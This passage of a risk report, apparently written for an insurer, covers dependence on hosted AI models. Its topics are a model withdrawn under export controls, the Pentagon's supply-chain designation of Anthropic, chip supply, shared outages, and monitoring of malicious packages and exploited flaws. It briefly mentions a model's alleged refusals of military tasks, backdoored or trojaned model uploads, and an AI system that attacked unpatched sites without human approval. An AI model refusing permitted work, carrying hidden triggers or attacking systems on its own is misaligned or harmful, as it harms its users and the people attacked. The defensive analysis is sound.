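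When Fable 5 became available again, Anthropic had added a stricter filter, which blocks more harmless coding requests than before and passes them to Opus 4.8. Anthropic announced this change, though any hosted model can also change without notice. Even with the announcement, a customer who had tested the model on 11 June needed to test it again in July.

A service with 99.5% availability is down for about 44 hours a year. The withdrawal lasted about 430 hours, which is as much downtime as that service would have in about ten years. It probably did less harm than an outage of that length usually would, because few companies could have come to rely on a model that was three days old. The same order would have done much more harm if customers had been using the model for a year.

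### Could it happen again?

This was the first known use of US export controls against a particular AI model, according to the National Law Review article, and its legal basis is disputed. A Harvard Law Review essay describes the export regulations as a poor fit for a hosted model because users receive its answers but not its weights. A short-lived rule would have created a control category for weights, but the administration rescinded it in May 2025. The June controls ended before a court could settle the dispute.

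The government may well use them again. Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's Super Intelligence Task Force, has said it would probably do so against a company that does not "cooperate", according to the Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* The administration also has an unpublished framework for testing advanced models before release. Outsiders don't know which models it covers, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary in name only. Cato is libertarian and the Center is progressive, so their shared complaint about unwritten rules carries some weight.

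There is a reasonable case for acting fast, because a model that can find and exploit software flaws could do serious damage in days, and a recall that waits for a hearing might come too late. Anthropic itself accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. The insurer can't predict an order whose criteria are secret, so it can only decide in advance what it would do the morning after one is issued.

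### The Pentagon's "supply-chain risk" label

In security work, a supply-chain risk is the chance that a component, or someone who can change it, will harm the system. In US procurement law, the term also means a formal finding that lets the government exclude a company from contracts. The Pentagon made that finding about Anthropic in March 2026.

The dispute began with negotiations over the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes and would not let a vendor decide how it used a tool it had bought. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened either to declare the company essential to national security under the Defense Production Act or to designate it a supply-chain risk, according to Mondaq's *Developments In Anthropic Challenges To Department Of War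 Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, although the two claims seem incompatible.

On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, but said Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. The formal designation letters, which Anthropic received on 4 March, relied on two laws. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the government had never publicly designated a company under the first, Section 3252, which applies only when "less intrusive measures" are not reasonably available. Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

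| | Section 3252 (defence procurement) | Section 4713 (Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in California | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | 27 August: unlawful and permanently blocked | 25 September: upheld, 2–1 |
| Main reason | The Pentagon was punishing Anthropic for public criticism and gave it no chance to respond | Anthropic trains the model and could change it, and its motives don't matter |
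| Effect | Contractors may deal with Anthropic outside their military work | The Pentagon may remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in work for the department |

The two courts also disagreed about the technical evidence. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* reports that the California judge, Rita Lin, found a "core misunderstanding" of Anthropic's technology in the Pentagon's risk assessment. In the appeal, the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) says that the appeals court considered it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory push updates. The appeals court also cited tasks the model had supposedly refused, a problem Anthropic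 had since resolved.

The appeals court was right that whoever trains a model can influence what it does, but this is true of every AI supplier, including the eight companies whose AI the Pentagon had agreed to use on classified systems by May. Anthropic differed in having named two uses it would not allow. A military customer has good reason to care about that, since a tool that won't carry out an order is unavailable when it is needed. The label still isn't evidence of a backdoor, a flaw or a theft, so the insurer has no reason to treat it as a security notice.

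By mid-November Anthropic had challenged the September ruling, which remained in force. The ruling covers only work for the Defense Department, not for the rest of the federal government (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). An insurer with a Pentagon contract could not use Claude on that contract but could use it for household claims.

*US Federal Government And Anthropic*, by Harris and Cho, cites early reports that some defence contractors stopped using Claude after the February announcement while others waited. The first court order blocking the announced action came 27 days later. A customer can therefore lose a supplier because of an announcement that a judge later finds illegal.

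### Who makes AI chips

Hardware has fewer suppliers than models do. Nvidia designs most of the accelerators that companies can buy. AMD is its main rival, and Google and Amazon design chips mostly for their own clouds. One manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan, makes nearly all these chips. The research firm TrendForce estimates that TSMC earned about 70% of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in mid-2025.

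Accelerators for large models also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks memory chips so that data reaches the processor faster. Three companies make almost all of it. Chipmakers print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells.

| Step | Main companies | What replacing a supplier involves |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator design | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon | Weeks or months of adapting software, if other chips are available |
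| Fabrication | TSMC, with Samsung and Intel far behind | Redesigning the chip for another foundry, which can take a year or more |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Long tests before the accelerator's designer accepts another maker's memory |
| EUV lithography | ASML | No commercial alternative |

Replacing lost chip supply is slow. TSMC began building its first Arizona factory in 2021 and started mass production there at the end of 2024. Samsung, already one of the world's largest memory makers, announced a version of its high-bandwidth memory in February 2024, but according to press reports, it passed Nvidia's tests only in September 2025.

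A halt in chip production would take effect slowly, because chips already in data centres would keep working. A cloud company with 100,000 GPUs that lost 5% a year to failures and received no new ones would still have 95,000 after a year. But if it had planned to double its fleet, it would have less than half the computing power it expected, and its prices would probably rise. The insurer would most likely notice the shortage through a higher bill or a refusal to renew its lease. Labs that need far more chips every year would suffer first, and the insurer's hosted model depends on one of those labs.

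Politics can interrupt supply much faster than a factory problem. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November 2026. The Korea Times' *Nvidia establishes committee to oversee national security after Jensen Huang's departure* (2026) reports that he had come under scrutiny over his relationship with a businesswoman who used to lead Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. ITPro's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns* reports that the board said it expected customer commitments to continue uninterrupted. The board reinstated him before the end of the month.

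No public report shows that Nvidia's change of chief compliance officer delayed an order. The tighter controls that accompanied it matter more to buyers. Engadget's *NVIDIA's new chief compliance officer will report directly to Jensen Huang* cites a Financial Times report that Nvidia had blocked shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. A customer of a cloud provider in one of those countries could find that the provider had stopped expanding for reasons unrelated to the customer.

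### When two suppliers share one cloud

On 18 November 2025 users of both ChatGPT and Claude began to see error pages. OpenAI and Anthropic have separate models and servers, but both used Cloudflare, a company that filters and speeds up web traffic. Cloudflare had changed the permissions on a database, which doubled the size of a file that its bot-detection software loads. The file exceeded a built-in limit, and the software crashed. Most traffic recovered in about three hours. A month earlier, a fault in Amazon's Virginia data centres had disrupted many services for about 15 hours, including the AI search engine Perplexity.

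Such failures invalidate the usual calculation of how much a backup improves availability. Suppose the insurer can use either of two hosted models, each available 99.5% of the time. If they fail independently, both are down for 0.005 × 0.005 of the time, or about 13 minutes a year, so at least one is available 99.9975% of the time.

Now suppose both models run on one cloud that is up 99.7% of the time. Whenever the cloud is down, both models are down, so the pair can never do better than 99.7%. If each supplier is available a fraction a of the time, the cloud is up a fraction c, and the suppliers' other faults are independent, then at least one model works for a fraction

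A = c × [1 − (1 − a/c)²]

of the time. The table uses a = 99.5%.

| Availability of the shared cloud | At least one model works | Hours a year with neither |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (no shared failures) | 99.9975% | 0.2 |
| 99.9% | 99.898% | 8.9 |
| 99.7% | 99.6996% | 26.3 |
| 99.5% | 99.5% | 43.8 |

In the last row the cloud causes all of each supplier's downtime, so the second supplier adds nothing.

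Even the first row is too optimistic, because it assumes an instant switch. If the main model fails ten times a year and staff take half an hour each time to notice and switch, the insurer loses five hours a year. Automatic switching through the gateway would be faster, but every request would then depend on the gateway, another shared point of failure. An order covering all American labs would also remove two American suppliers at once, even if their data centres were separate.

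Suppliers rarely publish a full list of what they depend on, so the insurer can't look up c. But it can ask both suppliers which cloud and network companies they use, and compare their records of past outages. If the two suppliers' outages often begin in the same minute, those outages almost certainly have a common cause.

### Which fallback is worth paying for

The law firm Steptoe concluded from what happened in June that nothing critical should depend on a single model. How to follow that advice depends on the kind of loss.

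| Fallback | Covers a withdrawal like June's | Covers a shared cloud outage | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model from the same lab | Yes | No | Testing it and keeping prompts for it |
| Model from a second lab | Yes | Only if the outage misses the second lab | A second contract, more testing, and another company that receives letters |
| The insurer's own open-weight model | Yes | Only if its servers are elsewhere | Weaker drafts of difficult letters, and perhaps more GPUs |
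| Exit clause | No | No | Negotiation, and possibly a higher price |
| Handling letters by hand | Yes | Yes | Slower work and regular practice |

Suppose the insurer has 40 claims handlers who cost €45 an hour each. Each finishes six letters an hour with the assistant and four without it, so an hour's outage wastes a third of their time, worth €600. Suppose also that a second supplier costs €30,000 a year in testing and legal work. If it runs on the same cloud, which is available 99.7% of the time, it avoids about 17.5 hours of downtime a year, at roughly €1,700 an hour. If the two suppliers are fully independent, it avoids 43.6 hours, at about €690 an hour. Both figures exceed the €600 lost in an hour's outage, so neither arrangement is worth it for routine outages, especially as many happen at night.

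Long losses change the result. An 18-day withdrawal like June's includes 12 working days, or 84 hours at seven hours a day, and would cost about €50,000 in handlers' time. But an older model from the same lab would have covered most of that loss for much less money. A second supplier is worth paying for mainly if the insurer might lose access to all of the lab's models, through bankruptcy, a legal ban or a contract dispute, or if it runs a system that pays claims with no human handler to take over.

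A second supplier also adds a security risk, because it gives attackers another set of keys to steal and puts medical details in the hands of another company. If each supplier has a 1% chance of leaking the insurer's data in a year, sending letters to both every day nearly doubles the risk, to 1.99%. The insurer can avoid most of the extra risk by keeping the second account dormant, testing it each month on invented letters, and enabling its key only in an emergency. But when a popular model disappears, thousands of companies switch at once, and the second lab may give its regular customers priority over companies with dormant accounts.

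The insurer can fall back on the open-weight model it already runs, which nobody can withdraw remotely. An export order can stop new downloads, but the insurer's existing copy keeps working, even if the law later forbids its use. The model would write worse answers to difficult letters, so handlers would need to check its answers more carefully.

An exit clause can secure notice of a planned retirement, a refund and the return of data, but no contract could have obliged Anthropic to ignore a government order. Happy Mag's *A Four-Day Fable* reports that customers who had upgraded after 9 June could get a partial refund if they cancelled before 20 June. ANSSI and its partners advise checking that a reversibility clause is technically possible, down to the transfer rate. For example, transferring 50 terabytes of scanned claims over a connection of one gigabit per second takes 4.6 days at full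 speed, so a clause that gives the customer 48 hours to collect its files doesn't allow enough time.

Keeping a way to work without AI, as the French-led advice recommends, covers the widest range of failures because it needs no other supplier. How well it works depends on how much spare capacity the staff have. At seven hours a day, the 40 handlers can finish 1,680 letters with the assistant and 1,120 by hand. If 1,600 letters arrive each day, a day without the assistant leaves 480 unanswered. When the assistant returns, the handlers can clear only 80 extra letters a day, so each lost day takes six days to make up. After 12 lost days, the backlog is 5,760 letters and takes 72 working days to clear, which is more than three months. The €50,000 doesn't include that delay, which would matter more to a customer with a flooded kitchen than the handlers' wages would.

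ANSSI and its partners also warn of lock-in, in which people can no longer take over from a failed AI system. A handler hired this year may never have written a claims letter unaided. If lack of practice cuts handlers' unaided output from four letters an hour to three, the daily backlog in an outage rises from 480 letters to 760. Practice without the assistant for one afternoon a month would take up time in which the insurer could have produced about 280 letters, but it would also show whether handlers can still write four an hour unaided.

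## What continuous monitoring can catch, and how fast

The insurer can cancel a key, install a fix or switch to a fallback only after someone notices a problem. The security agencies recommend continuous monitoring so that someone notices in time. Their advice assumes that harm can occur before the next periodic review, and that monitoring gives warning early enough to reduce it. Both assumptions hold for only some kinds of harm.

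### What "continuous" means

The agencies don't define the word, but NIST's *Information Security Continuous Monitoring (ISCM) for Federal Information Systems and Organizations* (Dempsey, Chawla and colleagues, 2011) defines continuous monitoring as "maintaining ongoing awareness of information security, vulnerabilities, and threats" to support decisions about risk. According to a footnote, "continuous" means often enough to support those decisions, and data collection always happens at intervals, however short. A monthly check can therefore count as continuous monitoring if nothing it might reveal needs a faster decision, but a check at any frequency counts only if someone acts on the results.

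A one-off assessment describes a system at a single moment. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, Huang, Halak and Kang (2026) present a method that scores an AI project from its records, such as dependency lists and build logs. They applied it to frozen copies of five open-source projects. For KServe, a program for running models on servers, the summary risk score fell from 198 to 184 when they assumed stronger controls. Both scores apply only to that copy of KServe, and the next release could score differently. Because the method always gives the same result for the same copy, repeating it on every release would show what had changed.

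A yearly audit suits things that change slowly or that software can't check, such as whether staff know how to cancel a key. Continuous monitoring checks each item at its own interval, which Dempsey and colleagues would set by how often the item changes, how much damage a failure could do, and what attackers are currently exploiting. For example, the types of account in a system rarely change, but people leave the company regularly, so someone should check for former employees' accounts much more often. Events such as an incident or a major change to the system should trigger an immediate check.

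The table applies these principles to the insurer. The intervals are suggestions.

| Layer | Signal to watch | How often | What it can reveal | What escapes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model files | Hashes of the weights, chat template and settings | Every time the model loads | Any change since approval | Anything harmful that was there at approval |
| Model behaviour | Scores on a fixed set of test letters | Weekly, and after every change | Declining quality, or an unannounced change | A backdoor whose trigger is not in the tests |
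| Packages | Security notices matched to the inventory, and changes to the lockfile | Daily, and at every build | Known flaws and unexpected new packages | Malware that nobody has reported, and flaws in software missing from the inventory |
| Firmware and drivers | Versions, attestation reports and memory-error counts | At every start; hourly for errors | Outdated firmware and bursts of errors | Hidden circuits, physical attacks and undiscovered flaws |
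| Hosted services | Answers to fixed prompts, and spending on each key | Daily for answers, hourly for spending | A changed model, or a stolen key in use | Data that the supplier copies or keeps |
| Suppliers | Incident notices, retirement dates, ownership and finances | As notices arrive, and every quarter | A planned shutdown, a sale or financial trouble | Sudden government orders, and breaches the supplier hides |

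Two incidents from November 2026 show what the package row can miss. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) describes Java4Shell, a flaw that the research firm Calif made public on 17 November. Dependency scanners don't find it because it is in the Java runtime, the program that runs Java software, rather than in a library. Fixing it means replacing the runtime everywhere, including inside every container image. If its inventory listed only libraries, the insurer would have no reason to look for the flaw.

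The day before, Scott Helme of Report URI had found malicious code in scripts from Optimizely, a company that sells website testing. Visitors' browsers load these scripts from Optimizely's servers, so the code reached the websites of 178 organisations, including the BBC and HSBC, without entering their build systems. The code stole payment card numbers and replaced cryptocurrency addresses with the attacker's. A scan of the organisations' packages would not have found it. The insurer's claims assistant doesn't use such a script, but the web form where customers file their claims might.

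### How soon attackers exploit a new flaw

Published measures of this speed differ widely. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) counted 495 flaws first known to be exploited in the first half of 2026. The median time from publication of a flaw to evidence of an attack was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. The security company Rapid7 reports a median of five days, down from 8.5, between a flaw's publication and its entry in CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports an estimate by Mandiant, Google's incident-response unit, of a mean of minus seven days for 2025, meaning that attacks began on average seven days before the maker released a fix.

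The measures cover different flaws. Garrity's includes old flaws that attackers started using months or years later, which raises the median. CISA's list is much shorter. Garrity's company, VulnCheck, runs deliberately vulnerable machines to attract attackers. It saw attackers exploit 61 flaws on these machines, and only 12 of them were on CISA's list. Mandiant's figure is a mean, so a few flaws that attackers had used in secret for months could pull it below zero.

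Attackers were using 23% of the 495 flaws in Garrity's data, or about 116, on or before the day the flaws were published. No security notice could have warned of those in time, however quickly someone read it.

Some of the fastest cases involve AI software. On 17 March 2026, the developers of Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, published an advisory about a flaw that let anyone run code on an exposed server. The security company Sysdig set up vulnerable Langflow servers as decoys within hours of the advisory. Its *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) reports that the first attack came 20 hours after the advisory, although nobody had published a working exploit, and that an attacker was collecting keys and passwords by hour 25.

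In May, someone scanned for a flaw in PraisonAI, another agent tool, 3 hours and 44 minutes after the advisory was published, according to The Hacker News' *PraisonAI CVE-2026-44338 Auth Bypass Targeted Within Hours of Disclosure* (2026). The scanner confirmed that it could get in without a password but didn't run any agents, so it was still only looking for vulnerable systems.

Attackers were also quick to target the flaw in how LiteLLM checks API keys. An insurer that had stayed on version 1.82.6 would still have had this flaw. Paganini (2026), in *CVE-2026-42208*, puts the first attacks 36 hours after disclosure. SecurityWeek's *Fresh LiteLLM Vulnerability Exploited Shortly After Disclosure* dates the advisory to 20 April and says the attacks came days later. The two timelines may start from different announcements.

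These cases are unusual. According to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026), Google's researchers found that attackers had exploited only one in 431 of the flaws disclosed in the first eight months of 2026. The researchers also counted 2,076 flaws in AI-related software since January 2025, of which only a handful had confirmed attacks. Garrity lists 28 exploited flaws in AI systems for half a year, so the two sources must define AI software or exploitation differently.

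At three serious notices a year and the average rate of exploitation, the insurer would wait about 144 years for a flaw that attackers use. But gateway flaws are more likely than average to be exploited. Attackers used at least two LiteLLM flaws in 2026 alone, so the insurer should worry far more about a notice for its gateway than about one for a date-formatting library.

### Does harm outrun a periodic review?

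Suppose reviews come every I hours, the harm follows h hours after the danger begins, and staff need r hours to act on what they find. If the danger begins at a random time between two reviews, the chance that staff act before the harm is

P = (h − r) / I,

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. The table assumes that each review would recognise the danger and that staff need one hour to act.

| Time until harm | Yearly | Monthly | Weekly | Daily | Hourly |
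|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 hours (October's LiteLLM thief tests stolen cloud keys) | 0.04% | 0.5% | 2% | 15% | 100% |
| 20 hours (first attack on Langflow) | 0.2% | 3% | 11% | 79% | 100% |
| 5 days (Rapid7's median) | 1% | 16% | 71% | 100% | 100% |
| 80 days (Garrity's median) | 22% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A yearly review is too slow for every row of the table, so the agencies are right to reject it as the only check. A monthly review is fast enough for the typical exploited flaw by Garrity's measure but not by Rapid7's. The table understates how long any single company has, because the times in the last three rows run to the first known attack anywhere. Sysdig's decoys were open to the whole internet, whereas a gateway that only the insurer's own network can reach might never be attacked.

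The assumption of one hour to act is far too optimistic for installing fixes. According to Tenable (2026), Verizon's 2026 study of data breaches found that the median time to patch had risen from 32 days to 43. If r is 43 days, even hourly reviews protect the insurer only from harm that takes more than six weeks to arrive. Simulint's *Vulnerability Exploitation Is Now the #1 Way Attackers Get In* reports from the same study that 60% to 70% of known exploited flaws remained open after a week even at the best-run organisations. Those organisations probably already knew about the flaws, so more frequent checks would not have helped much.

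A temporary measure can be much faster than a full repair. Starting Java with one extra setting switches off the code that contains Java4Shell. An operator who can't update Langflow at once can block the vulnerable address. The insurer could turn the assistant off until an engineer is free, at a known cost of €600 an hour in handlers' time. For the gateway, a ten-minute emergency procedure is more useful than scanning at ten-minute intervals.

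In June 2026, CISA (2026) changed its rules to concentrate on the most dangerous flaws, telling federal agencies to judge each flaw by four criteria: whether the system is open to the internet, whether attackers already exploit the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control it gives them. CyberScoop reports that agencies have three days to fix a flaw that meets all four, and must also look for signs that someone has already broken in. This check matters because fixing a flaw doesn't remove an intruder or cancel a stolen key. Agencies have 180 days, until 7 December 2026, to meet the new deadlines. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for the US government, requires its suppliers to adopt matching rules by the same day.

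### Forty minutes on PyPI

A malicious package differs from a flaw, because it does its damage as soon as someone installs or runs it. Suppose a company builds its software b times a day, at random times, and always takes the newest version of every package. If a malicious release stays up for T minutes, the average number of builds that install it is

n = bT / 1,440,

since a day has 1,440 minutes. The chance that at least one build does so is

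P = 1 − e⁻ⁿ,

where e is about 2.718. With 200 builds a day and the 40 minutes that LiteLLM's March malware was available, n is 5.6 and the chance is 99.6%. At one build a day, the chance is 2.7%.

The insurer's real chance would have been higher than 2.7%, because both of LiteLLM's malicious releases appeared during European office hours. If it built its software once each working day, at a random time in an eight-hour day, it had an 8% chance of installing the March release and a 21% chance of installing the October release, which was up for about 101 minutes. Its chance of installing at least one was 28%. This calculation relies on hindsight, since hardly any package was hit twice in a year.

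A weekly scan would find the problem three and a half days later on average, and the thief would have the credentials all that time. The scan might also find nothing if it lists only what is installed today, because the next build after PyPI removed the malicious version would have installed an older, clean one. To learn that it had been exposed, the company would need a record of every version used in every build.

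Malicious uploads can stay available for much longer than 40 minutes. The fake torchtriton package was available for several days. The two Hugging Face models with a hidden trojan stayed up for about a week, though the templates that activated it were there for only the last three days. Somebody noticed all of these uploads, and we don't know how long undiscovered malware stays available.

### Waiting seven days

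Package tools can now block any version younger than a chosen age. After the March attack, LiteLLM planned to add this kind of waiting period, or cooldown, for its own dependencies, according to Dholakia and Jaff. A seven-day cooldown would have blocked both malicious LiteLLM releases for every user who had set one.

In *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026) examined 1,462 popular projects that used Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates. Within ten months of the release of Dependabot's cooldown feature, which adds a waiting period before updates are proposed, 135 of the projects had adopted it. Of the projects that set a general delay, 64% chose seven days. Of the 75 adoptions whose only known motive was security, 43 followed a warning from an automated checking tool.

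One project's settings contained `default: 4` where Dependabot expected `default-days: 4`. Dependabot ignored the line and delayed nothing, although the file appeared to impose a four-day wait. Dempsey and colleagues compare measurements from untested controls to readings from an uncalibrated scale. The insurer can test its own waiting period in a minute by requesting a package released yesterday and checking that the installer refuses it.

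A waiting period also delays urgent fixes. Going by Paganini's figure of 36 hours, an insurer that waited seven days to install LiteLLM's fix would have run a vulnerable gateway for five and a half days after attacks began. That delay is becoming more dangerous. In November 2026, Google's researchers found a server running an AI system that compared old and new versions of website software, worked out what each update had fixed, and attacked sites that hadn't installed it. No human approved the attacks, according to the Hindustan Times article *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook*.

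The solution is to delay ordinary updates but let security fixes through. But an attacker who controls a project can call a malicious release a security fix, so the publisher's claim shouldn't be enough. The insurer could require an advisory that someone outside the project has confirmed, and have an engineer approve the exception. It would need to do this perhaps three times a year.

Seven days is also short compared with how long most projects take to update. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) measured this delay in Maven, the main package system for Java. Projects with no sign of using Dependabot took a median of 110.6 days to adopt a release that fixed a security flaw. Those with evidence of Dependabot's security updates, which start only once the flaw has a public advisory, took 73.2 days. Projects that had configured Dependabot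 to propose every new version took 10.4 days. Even with a seven-day wait, the last group would have been several times faster than the others. Some of the difference probably comes from the kind of team that sets up such a tool. Someone also has to accept each proposal. In one sample of 31 proposals, Dependabot had opened nine before the flaw became public, but the projects adopted those fixes only afterwards.

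Another objection is that waiting works only if other people don't wait. If every user held back for seven days, malware that people discover through its victims would be found a week later. The March malware came to light partly because it crashed a user's computer. In October, however, several security companies spotted the malicious release within six minutes. If automatic scanners can do that regularly, waiting doesn't depend on early victims.

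Patient attackers can keep malicious code hidden for longer than an organization waits before installing a new software release. The backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool found on most Linux systems, went unnoticed for about five weeks in 2024. A longer delay would catch more such cases but leave ordinary bugs unfixed for longer, and no published study shows which length is best.

### How soon anyone notices an intruder

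Kutscher reports that in Mandiant's 2025 investigations, intruders spent a median of 14 days inside a network before anyone detected them, up from 11 the year before. For espionage, the median was 122 days. Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases and learned from an outsider or the attacker in the rest. The figures cover only cases serious enough for someone to call Mandiant, and none is specific to AI. Still, 14 days is far longer than the four and a half hours that October's LiteLLM thief waited before testing stolen keys.

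Old records can matter as much as fast alerts. Mandiant found that intruders using malware called BRICKSTORM had stayed for nearly 400 days. Many companies delete their logs after 90 days, so they could discover an intruder and never learn how the break-in happened. The insurer can keep a year of build records and gateway logs cheaply, provided it removes customers' medical details first.

Warnings can come early enough when they are based on attackers' behavior. Sysdig points out that the Langflow attackers all did much the same thing after getting in, running a system command through Python and sending the output to an outside server. A monitor can flag this behavior whichever flaw the attacker used, so it could also catch attacks on some of the 23% of exploited flaws that were under attack by the day of publication. Sysdig sells such a monitor, but its timeline supports the argument. Almost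 five hours passed between the first attack on its decoys and the first theft of keys. Someone who saw the first alarm and disconnected the servers within that time would have kept the keys safe.

Defenders can't count on having five hours to respond. Criminals who break into a network often hand it over to another group that does the real damage. Kutscher reports that the median time before this handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in. A person can't respond in 22 seconds, so the only effective defenses are blocking the attack automatically or ensuring that the compromised system never had access to anything valuable.

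### Alarms and the people who answer them

Kutscher advises companies to treat even routine malware alerts as urgent. Whether they can do so depends on how many alerts they get. If the insurer runs ten automatic checks a day and each gives a false alarm once in 200 days, it would get about 18 false alarms a year. At half an hour each, it could investigate them all in nine hours a year. A cloud company running the same ten checks on each of 10,000 servers would get 500 false alarms a day and need more than 30 people to investigate them.

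Too few real alarms can also be a problem. If the insurer suffers one real attack in ten years, about one alarm in 180 is genuine, and whoever answers them may stop taking them seriously. This already happens to maintainers of open-source projects. Tanaka and colleagues cite earlier research in which developers accepted only about a third of automated update proposals, and another study in which many notifications from a similar tool were distracting and had no benefit. The insurer can remove many useless alerts by matching notices to its inventory. Google's count includes more than 1,500 flaws in AI-related software disclosed in eight months of 2026, or about six a day, and most of them concern products the insurer has never installed.

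Staffing the monitoring around the clock costs far more than the checks themselves. A year has 8,760 hours and one person works about 1,600 of them, so keeping someone on duty at all times takes five or six people. At €60 an hour, that is about €526,000 a year, which is far too much to spend on an assistant that drafts letters. An outside monitoring firm would spread the cost across many customers, but it would need permission to disconnect systems in the middle of the night.

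A cheaper option is to turn the gateway off outside working hours. If the claims handlers work 50 hours a week, it can be off for the other 118. An attacker can then reach it for less than a third of the week, and someone is always at work when an alarm sounds. If a thief has already copied the key, the AI lab will still accept it at any hour, so the insurer would also need to ask the lab for a spending limit.

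### When the monitor is the weak point

Every monitoring tool is another dependency, and many have wide access. The March theft of LiteLLM's credentials began with a compromised security scanner, Trivy. Garrity found that security tools were among the products attackers exploited fastest in the first half of 2026, along with developer tools and programs for managing other computers. He suggests that attackers target these products because many companies install them and give them wide access.

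Monitoring tools can also expose information about the hardware they monitor. NVIDIA's DCGM Exporter reads each GPU's temperature, memory use, power consumption and errors, and publishes them on a web page for other monitoring software to collect. Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* reports that the security company Lava searched the internet for such pages between March and May 2026 and found more than 2,000 servers that showed them to anyone, without a password or encryption. The servers belonged to nearly 300 organisations and exposed data on more than 12,000 GPUs, worth an estimated $100 million.

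About a quarter of these servers also offered debugging pages. Some of those pages let visitors keep requests open indefinitely, so enough requests at once could use up the exporter's memory and crash it. Lava first assumed that careless operators had switched the pages on, then found that they were on by default in NVIDIA's official version. NVIDIA rated the flaw, CVE-2026-47483, at 8.2 out of 10 in severity and published a security bulletin on 28 July. Version 4.8.2 fixes the flaw.

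A crash can slow down programs on the server and, more worryingly, stop the operator from seeing GPU errors, but it doesn't let an attacker change an AI model or steal its weights. A burst of memory errors is the best early sign of a Rowhammer attack, and an attacker could hide it by crashing the exporter first. The exposed page would also help the attacker plan, since it lists the exact model of each GPU, and some are far more vulnerable than others. Nobody has reported an attack that combined a crash with Rowhammer.

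It isn't always clear who should have closed these pages. The GPU cloud company Voltage Park confirmed that its customers had installed all 71 of the exposed DCGM exporters in its network. In Cybernews' *Nvidia monitoring bug could have knocked AI offline*, Lava's co-founder Yakir Kadkoda blames both sides, because cloud companies add GPUs faster than they can secure them and customers often don't know what they are exposing. The insurer can check whether its own monitoring pages are exposed by trying to open them from a home internet connection, where they should not load.

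A monitor makes the insurer safer only if it removes more risk than it adds. Suppose the insurer has a 5% chance of a serious incident each year, and a monitor would prevent 30% of such incidents, lowering the risk by 1.5 percentage points. If a compromised monitor could do as much damage as one of these incidents, it is worth having only if the chance of a compromise is below 1.5% a year. A monitor with full access to every server and key might fail this test, but one that can only read error counts passes easily, because an attacker who controls it gains very little.

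A monitor should have read-only access, store only the keys it needs, and be pinned to a specific version like any other package. Missing data should also trigger an alert. If a GPU metrics exporter normally reports every minute and has sent nothing for five, someone should find out why before assuming that the GPUs are fine.

### Where pinning, waiting or isolation does more

Monitoring prevents harm when the warning comes before the damage and the response is quick. A hash check stops an altered model from loading. A notice about a flaw that nobody has yet exploited gives the insurer time to install the fix, and a notice that the lab will retire a model gives it time to test a replacement. Weekly test letters can reveal a slow fall in quality before it affects many customers.

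Monitoring usually only shortens the harm from stolen keys, silent changes to the hosted model and intruders in the cloud company's firmware. The victim whose keys an illegal reseller used for nearly eight hours lost almost $1 million. At the same rate, the loss would have been limited to about $125,000 if an alert had led the victim to cancel the keys within the first hour. But faster detection does little for leaked data, because whoever receives a customer's medical report in the first minute keeps it.

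Pinning versions and waiting before installing new ones protect far better than any scan against a malicious release that is gone within two hours. Isolation protects better than scanning against a flaw that attackers exploit before it is published, because a gateway is hard to attack if the internet cannot reach it, and hard to steal from if it can reach only approved addresses. Tests cannot reliably find a backdoor in a model's weights, however often they run, but isolation limits the damage it can do. Monitoring could not have kept Fable 5 available in June, when only a tested substitute helped.

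Pinned versions still need monitoring for newly disclosed flaws, but this is much easier than inspecting every new release, because other people publish the flaws.

### A schedule for the insurer

The steps below start with those that take little work and have a large effect. The times are rough estimates of one engineer's time in the first year, including setup.

| Order | Step | How often | Days in the first year | Main effect |
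|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pin packages, container images and the model; allow outgoing connections only to approved addresses | Once, with a check at every build | 3 | Keeps out new malicious releases and blocks most theft of keys |
| 2 | Hold ordinary updates for seven days, with an exception for confirmed security fixes | Every update | 1 | Avoids most short-lived malware |
| 3 | Give each AI provider's key a low daily limit that the provider enforces | Once, with hourly alerts | 1 | Caps the loss from a stolen key |
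| 4 | Switch the gateway off outside office hours | Every night and weekend | 1 | Removes more than two-thirds of the hours in which an attacker could reach it |
| 5 | Match security notices to the inventory, and name one person and a deputy to act on them | Daily | 4 | Shortens exposure to known flaws |
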